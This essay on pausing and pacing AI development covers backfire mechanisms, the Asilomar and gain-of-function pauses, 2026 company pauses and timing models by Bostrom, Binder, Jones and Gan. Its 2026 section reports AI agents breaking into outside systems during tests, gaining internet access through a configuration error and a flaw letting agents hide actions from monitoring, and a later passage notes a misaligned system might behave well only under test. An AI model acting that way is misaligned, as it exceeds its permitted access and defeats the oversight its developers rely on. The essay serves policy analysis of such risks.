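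Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was leaving out too many of growth's other effects. Growth tends to bring better education and public discussion, which Christiano expected to help people handle advanced AI well. He thought this would hold even if AI arrived very suddenly, though he considered that unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that if growth's effects on AI matter far more than its other effects, only the AI effects should decide the question. He put the odds between two to one and four to one that friendly AI involves problems that are unusually hard to divide. Yudkowsky questioned his conclusion because of the debate but did not abandon it.

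These arguments were informal, and nobody had data on how well either kind of research can be divided up. General economic growth is also a poor guide to how fast AI advances. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth while speeding up research on technology with military uses. Safety researchers would then have less time, even though growth had slowed.

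## How attempts to slow down succeed or fail

A government that decides to delay a technology must then bring the delay about, and a bungled attempt can leave the world in more danger than no attempt. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most involve one of four mechanisms: the work moves to less careful people, an overhang builds up, the pause comes too early or has empty rules, or the pause never ends.

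### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause slows only the developers who obey it. Others gain ground, and those who ignore a safety rule are probably less careful than those who follow it. This can happen within one country. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security would push AI work from companies into the military, where he expects more destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. An international ban could drive work into secret programmes, and accusations of cheating might lead to conflict between countries.

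Suppose a careful country would launch a technology with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a careless country would launch it with a 30 percent chance. The careful country is ahead and has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 14 percent. It then pauses for safety work, which cuts its own risk to 6 percent. If the pause lowers its chance of finishing first to 50 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 18 percent. If it still has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, the overall chance falls to 13.2 percent. The pause helps as long as the careful country keeps more than a two in three chance of finishing first.

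How much ground a country loses by pausing depends on whether its rival can advance alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, argues that much of China's progress in AI comes from training on the output of American systems and using American discoveries. If so, an American pause would slow Chinese companies too. The group adds that American companies cannot yet keep a foreign government from stealing their systems. A country that races ahead may therefore have its best system stolen by its rival soon after finishing it, while one that uses a pause to improve its security could end up with a larger lead.

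Work is also less likely to move elsewhere if it depends on something scarce that inspectors can count, such as large numbers of advanced chips. A pause is much easier to evade when any small laboratory can do the research with ordinary equipment.

### What builds up during a pause

A pause on training new AI systems doesn't necessarily stop people from making chips, building data centres or inventing more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use everything that has accumulated. This accumulation is called an overhang, and it can turn several years of gradual progress into one jump.

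Gan's model of AI development illustrates the size of the effect. At full speed, developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Their computing power doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. Suppose they pause at the start of that period while their computing power keeps growing, then devote the usual share of it to research when they restart.

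| Length of pause | Time from restart to finish | How much later they finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 4 years | 2 months | 32 months |

A one-year pause delays the finish by only five months. Developers also go through the most dangerous stages faster than they would have without the pause, so they have less time to notice a fault in each one.

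The jump happens only if developers are allowed to use all the extra computing power at once. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original 18-month schedule by using one eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. An adaptive speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose could enforce such a schedule, but officials would have to apply it when developers had the most to gain from breaking it. An overhang also stays small if the pause is short, or if chip manufacturers stop expanding because nobody is allowed to use their chips.

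Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the harm from a pause depends on what would have happened without it. If a sudden acceleration of AI was already coming and was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, so the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, years of stored-up chips could cause a sudden acceleration that would not otherwise have happened. People who are fairly optimistic about AI therefore have more reason than pessimists to worry about such an overhang of chips.

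Bostrom adds that a pause deprives people of the chance to live with weaker systems and adapt to them. In his most extreme case, the pause holds until someone can build a dangerous system on a home computer, and by then nobody can control who does so.

### Pauses that come too early or never end

If developers stop before their technology is dangerous, they may find little to fix, and the public may conclude that the pause was pointless. People will then be less willing to accept a later pause that would be useful. Bostrom thinks that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause can have this effect, because those who gave the warning lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. People who give warnings can protect their credibility by stating in advance which test results should start and end a pause, so that the public can judge them by those results.

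A badly designed rule can be useless no matter when it is passed. Legislators in a hurry may require paperwork that delays useful products and takes up safety staff's time without reducing the main danger. To avoid this, a rule has to limit something that officials can measure and that is closely connected to the danger. These requirements often conflict. For example, officials can count chips, but the number of chips is a poor guide to risk, and nobody knows how to measure the chance of catastrophe itself.

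A pause can also continue after it has served its purpose. Bostrom compares the people who must decide on a launch to a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute. Officials might likewise think "not today" on each planned launch date. Repeated delays could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades will suit each group in turn.

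Some precautions have lasted decades. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

Rivalry makes an endless pause less likely because a competitor will eventually go ahead, but it also lets people evade a pause by working elsewhere. Preventing this requires strong enforcement, and Bostrom fears that the institutions built to provide it could push the world towards totalitarianism. An expiry date offers some protection, since supporters of the pause must then win the argument again to extend it.

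### One company, one country or many

Of the three kinds of pause Bostrom compares, the easiest to arrange is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new laws or inspectors. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, though the competitor may agree to stop as well if the case for caution is very clear. But the pause is short, since by Bostrom's estimate the leading AI company is only a few months ahead.

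A national moratorium can last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater chance that the work moves to the military or that someone uses the technology to seize power. Bostrom expects a moratorium that officials design as a practical measure to end more readily than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. Allowing a launch as soon as a system meets a government safety standard might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone.

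An international agreement could delay development by years or even decades. If it covers armies as well as companies and inspectors can verify it, it also prevents military projects from continuing during the pause. But it builds up a larger overhang, and it is the pause most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left outside it to continue development. Bostrom also describes a narrower agreement for a situation in which American and Chinese projects are level and close to a dangerous system. Both could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

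He finds the first kind relatively attractive, which fits his view that researchers learn most about safety in the months after a system first exists. Someone who thinks the safety problem needs ten years of work can't get that much time from one company's lead, and has to accept the dangers of a wider agreement.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA, and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread among people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics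 or DNA from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

The letter also called for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists gathered at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In four days they agreed to replace the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into rules for its grant holders. Some of the riskiest work still had to wait until suitable laboratories and bacteria were ready.

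Researchers spent most of those seven months working out precautions and learned little about the danger. The evidence came later, from experiments done under those precautions. In the late 1970s, for example, government scientists tested in a high-security laboratory whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could infect mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

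The moratorium avoided most of the problems on Bostrom's list. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who ran them knew one another, so there was no obvious place for the work to move. Hardly any companies depended on it yet. The pause lasted seven months, which was too short for much of an overhang to build up. Before the pause began, the organisers had already planned the meeting that would end it.

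The moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments had no effect on governments that kept their work secret. The Soviet Union was then setting up a large hidden programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and the organisers of Asilomar left weapons off the agenda. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart their work. It is weak evidence about how much safety they gain, because the postponed experiments turned out to pose little danger and we can't say that the moratorium prevented an accident.

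### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. Most are harmless, but some might make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for new experiments that might do this to influenza or to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, although the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended on 19 December 2017.

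Officials used the pause to commission a study of the risks and benefits, which ran to about a thousand pages, and an advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. Neither the study nor the board settled how dangerous that part was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, whose flu experiments had helped start the dispute, estimated a chance millions of times lower. Both sides lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and stopping the experiments did not provide it.

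When the pause ended, a panel in the US health department began to review risky proposals before the government funded them. By early 2019 it had approved two flu projects of the kind that had started the argument. At first the panel did not publish its reviews, and other scientists objected.

The pause applied only to American government money, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on without it. It was also unclear which research the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, whether its plans fell under the pause. The NIH accepted that they did not, but critics still dispute this. In May 2025, more than seven years after the pause ended without settling the matter, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding until officials had written stricter rules.

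Scientists achieved more in the seven months before Asilomar than the American government did in these three years, probably because the scientists' question was easier. They asked which precautions suited which experiment, and experts could agree on that in a few days. The government asked whether the research was worth the risk at all, which depends partly on values and partly on accident statistics that nobody had.

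### How often people slow technologies down

Grace argues that people are wrong to think of slowing a technology as radical or futile. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Few scientists try to alter the genes of future children, even though a country that did so might gain an advantage and, as far as she knows, no explicit agreement between countries prevents it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

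She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If such a potentially valuable drug could go undeveloped for eleven years when nobody was trying to hold it back, deliberate restraint may be easier than it looks.

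Grace criticises all-or-nothing thinking, such as treating a temporary delay as no delay, or a rule that misses some projects as worthless. The example of the careful and careless countries supports her, because an incomplete pause still lowered the danger when the careful country kept most of its lead. She also doesn't think restraint always requires a treaty. If developers understand that a technology would probably kill them, most have no reason to build it, whatever their rivals do.

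Grace's list is better evidence that slowdowns happen than that they do good. The strep A ban probably let many people die, and where nuclear power stalled, some countries burned more coal. Most of her examples are technologies that a country can do without and still feel secure. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test of restraint under military pressure, and the result is mixed. Nine countries have them today, but many others could have built them and did not, and South Africa dismantled the small arsenal it had built. Grace doesn't claim that any particular slowdown of AI would be wise. She thinks the first guess about whether it would be should be "probably", and that people should examine the options before dismissing them.

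In a short note for AI Impacts, her research group, she gives a reason for care that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. The first very capable AI systems will shape the next ones, so early choices may decide which of many possible futures people get. Developers who take the first option available may miss a much better one.

### The company pauses of 2026

Two AI companies suspended some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their systems acted outside the limits set for them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, the company then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

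OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. During the pause, the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, as well as one in a data compression tool that many other companies use.

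On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

These were pauses of Bostrom's first kind, and they were far too short to create much of an overhang. Like the scientists at Asilomar, OpenAI had a definite task to finish in September. The two companies showed that a developer in a close race will stop for a few weeks after a publicly known incident, but it is much less certain that one would stop for a year because of a danger nobody has yet seen.

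OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

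### Proposals to pace AI

Several groups proposed longer and more organised slowdowns in the same months. The most ambitious is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence is on course for 2030, and the American and Chinese governments together delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would advance slowly, in a way that each side could verify. They would reveal everything about their work except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that outsiders could check it.

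A ten-year slowdown would create a huge overhang, for which the plan proposes a drastic remedy. According to Forethought, the United States would move nearly all its data centres to Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China. China could then disable the chips if the United States broke the agreement. The scheme is called "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that China would accept similar terms. This would remove most of the reward for cheating. But each country would have to let its main rival shut down a large part of its economy, which would require so much trust that the scheme would be largely unnecessary.

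That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. Because they asked for the means to slow down later, their request is less likely to look premature if nothing goes wrong in the next few years.

The AI Futures Project responded with four measures that the United States could take alone:

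- A temporary halt, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This is simple to enforce, but companies could still improve their methods and stockpile training data.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would be paying to help its competitors.
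- A rule that companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group considers the last measure the best in theory, because it rewards companies for becoming safer in any way they can. It also admits that 1 percent is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Shares of computing power measure danger more crudely, but cheating on them is easier to detect.

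The group's members agree that strict pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting strict pacing now is clearly worthwhile and others see little benefit, but all favour a moderate trial so that officials can gain experience.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan's summary, he argued that slowing down could provide a year or two for safety research and testing, and that current models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell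 the public what a company is doing, but they don't slow it down. The other two steps would, but they depend on agreements that nobody has made yet.

Critics have raised several objections to these plans. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. That is a poor objection to a slowdown, because a 10 percent chance of destruction could be reason enough for one. The newsletter Faster, Please! dismisses all of *AI 2040* because it considers a key premise absurd. But a recommendation can be sound even if the story that illustrates it is unlikely. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the objections, also points out that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

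The political objections are harder to answer. Axios mentions a deadlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only recently begun to take AI safety seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. One reader commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to let them continue under a treaty. If that is right, a successful campaign for a slowdown could lead to the military control that Bostrom warns about.

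In its proposals for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk everyone else must bear. But governments may take years to act, and companies will keep setting the pace until they do.

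## How long to wait: the timing models

Bostrom's 2026 paper treats the choice between speed and delay as a calculation. The best date for his heart patient's surgery depends on how quickly surgeons are improving, how many good years a successful operation would bring, and how much the patient dislikes risk. Bostrom assigns numbers to the same factors for superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today.

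### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model allows two choices: launch superintelligence now, or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when:

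(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The limit depends on how much a success would lengthen and improve people's lives. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because it is based on a comparison between launching today and never launching. A patient might accept a 90 percent chance of dying in surgery if it were the only operation she could ever have, but she would be foolish to accept it if a surgeon next year will lose half as many patients.

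### The best date

Bostrom next lets people delay the launch while safety research continues. His formula uses these quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch, and t* is the best value of t.
- m₀ is the hazard rate of death before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year.
- m₁ is the hazard rate of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
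- r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt).

The average number of years that people alive today can still expect is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers the total. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives:

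t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

By that date the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Under the formula, it is therefore best to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than that level, or immediately if it is already lower today.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the expression in square brackets is 2.68, so the best wait is 9.4 years. The table gives the results for other rates of safety progress.

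| Risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, a year's delay adds too little safety to make up for the people who die during it. If it removes half the risk each year, the launch becomes fairly safe within a few years, and waiting longer adds little.

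In the 10 percent example, people alive today can expect to live 700 more years on average if the launch happens immediately and about 910 if it happens after 9.4 years, although about a fifth of them would die during the wait.

That last figure shows a weakness in the model. A hazard rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average life expectancy, but far fewer than 2.5 percent of people die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so fewer people would die during the next few years of delay than the formula assumes. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the best wait in this example would be about 19 years, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9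 and 19 years.

### What is best for humanity's survival

For the impersonal view, Bostrom cites a very simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder's model ignores individual deaths and asks how to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Let h be the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, and suppose that a successful launch would end that danger. If p(t) is the risk of launching after t years, humanity's chance of survival is:

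e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting improves this chance as long as the probability of a successful launch grows proportionally faster than the other dangers reduce the probability of reaching the launch. If safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to h/(h + r).

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. If h is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is about 0.9 percent.

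| Launch date | Average years left for people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 910 | 81% |
| After 37.7 years | 565 | 95% |

The two views lead to very different advice from the same facts about safety research. For people alive today, waiting 38 years is worse than launching immediately with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. But launching after 9.4 years gives up 14 percentage points of humanity's chance of survival.

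The two rules have almost the same form, though. Because m₁ is so small, Bostrom's threshold is close to m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's threshold with the death rate of individuals in place of the hazard rate for humanity. Individuals die much more often than civilisations, so a person-affecting planner would wait less time.

The best wait in Binder's model is not always long. If other dangers posed a 1 percent annual risk to humanity, it would be about 17 years, and the launch would then carry a risk of 8.7 percent. A government that feared for its own survival might use an annual rate that high even if humanity as a whole was safer, and would then launch too soon for everyone else.

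### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom adds several complications to his basic model. The table shows how three of them change the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years of life by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
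| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People are moderately averse to risking their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting usually favours delay, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting has the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life soon. If life would be twice as good, discounting shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7 years.

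Further improvements to the future shorten the wait by less and less. In this example, life ten times as good would shorten it to 4.1 years, and no improvement could shorten it below 3.6. Once the benefit is huge, people care most about living to receive it, and waiting a few years for a safer launch can improve their chances.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He represents this reluctance with a formula in which each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, and he bases the strength of the reluctance on surveys in health economics.

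How long to wait also depends on changes in the death rate. Waiting would become more dangerous if systems just short of superintelligence helped terrorists make weapons or set off a war, and safer if a treatment for ageing were developed. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They could sensibly wait 50 years for a safe launch, because their risk of dying in that time would be lower than the risk people now face over ten years.

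The best date also differs by person. In the basic example, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she would lose very little by waiting a decade or two.

Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He rejects the argument for a later launch that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life. One reason he gives is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

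### Tests before the launch

In the models so far, everyone knows how dangerous a launch would be. Bostrom also considers a system whose risk could be any of seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Developers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that a system is safe.

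By the time developers run the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 percent to 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the model, testing can shorten or lengthen the wait, but it always improves the average outcome.

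Testing improves the outcome only if developers act on the results, as Bostrom says, and if dangerous systems fail more tests than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) might hide both its goals and its abilities. If the most dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well, developers would learn much less from a pass than Bostrom's arithmetic implies.

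### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably progresses unevenly. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In phase 1, nobody yet has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, so researchers can study only weaker ones. In phase 2, they have the real system and can examine it under controlled conditions, perhaps with its help. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

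The formula shows why this leads to a short pause. Suppose that once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. The table of safety progress above gives the risk at which it is best to launch: 1 percent in the first period, 3.4 percent in the second and 32 percent in the third.

If the risk starts at 20 percent, it falls to about 11 percent after three months and to 5.6 percent after fifteen. The risk stays above the threshold until then, so waiting is worthwhile. Then research slows down and the threshold jumps to 32 percent, so it is time to launch. If the risk started at 99 percent, the best pause would still be fifteen months, although the risk at launch would be 28 percent. If it started at 2 percent, the best pause would be three months. So for a wide range of starting risks,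 the pause should last about as long as the period of fast learning.

Bostrom also considers a planner who can shorten phase 1. In many of his scenarios she should do so, because a year of phase 1 improves safety less than the early months of phase 2 do. In one case, where developers would otherwise need five years to build the system, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is based on this calculation.

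His calculation leaves out much of the danger of hurrying. In it, a planner who shortens phase 1 loses some years of early safety research, but her researchers make no more mistakes per year. The evidence from protein structures and the tile game suggests that people make more mistakes when they hurry. If a rushed phase 1 produced a more dangerous system, or left developers too close to their rivals to stop, the planner could lose more than she gained.

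### How much risk extra wealth can justify

Bostrom's models measure success mainly in years of life. Economists more often measure it in consumption, and this makes people far less willing to accept risk. Bostrom describes *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long she should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

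A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and both the growth and the risk end when the planner switches it off. Another year of AI is worthwhile if a 10 percent rise in consumption outweighs a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. Suppose a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption today.

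| Effect of doubling consumption on the value of an extra dollar | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 40 years | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| Falls to an eighth | 2.4 years | 2.4% |

The more sharply the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer, the sooner the planner should stop. Economists disagree about how sharply it falls, and the acceptable risk in this example ranges from about 2 percent to 33 percent depending on the rate assumed.

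According to Bostrom, Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. They would then be risking their lives to gain more years of life, which they don't tire of as they would of a third car. Bostrom's high tolerance for risk therefore depends on superintelligence greatly extending life. His argument for an early launch would be much weaker if superintelligence only made people rich.

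### Promises about safety and delay

All the timing models need a figure for safety progress, and nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that figure. She might promise a ceiling on the hazard rate of catastrophe in every month. She might also promise a deadline for each stage of development, so that a rival doesn't overtake. If safety research is unproductive, a company will need more time to meet the ceiling than the deadline allows. The regulator can therefore guarantee both only if she knows that safety research meets some minimum level of productivity.

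In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard rate would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

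Gan then describes a plan that keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has grown by then, so development needs only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to safety research. At the 69 percent minimum, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work if research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed.

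Under the plan, customers receive nothing until the 30 months are over and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, seven and a half months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore allow the same promises with a much smaller loss to customers.

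The ceiling by itself offers little protection. A company that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The plan's risk is much lower only because the hazard rate stays below the ceiling for most of that time.

These figures rest largely on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measured risks. A lower chance of catastrophe at full speed would leave the 57 and 69 percent limits unchanged, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. They do depend on other assumptions, such as how much early safety research helps with later systems.

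Gan's results also make Bostrom's late pause look less attractive. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. In another scenario, as systems improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and early knowledge loses half its value. The best pause then begins in month 9, but it leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 30 percent for a pause at the beginning.

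Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they expect danger at different stages of development. In Bostrom's models, a finished system can't cause a catastrophe until somebody launches it, so researchers can study it safely. In Gan's, a system can escape control while its developers are still building and testing it. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests, so at least some of the danger comes before launch.

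### Objections to Bostrom's premises

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns its omission of future generations. Haggstrom was shocked that a leading writer on existential risk had ignored them. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a convenient defence. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but policymakers may still take the conclusions as advice. Other readers argued online that people alive today care about humanity's future, so even an analysis of existing people's interests should include it.

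Bostrom has replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that philosophers can make progress by examining one part at a time, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but even a modest concern for future people changes the results a lot. In the basic example, suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining years to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent. So anyone who gives some weight to both moral views should wait considerably longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

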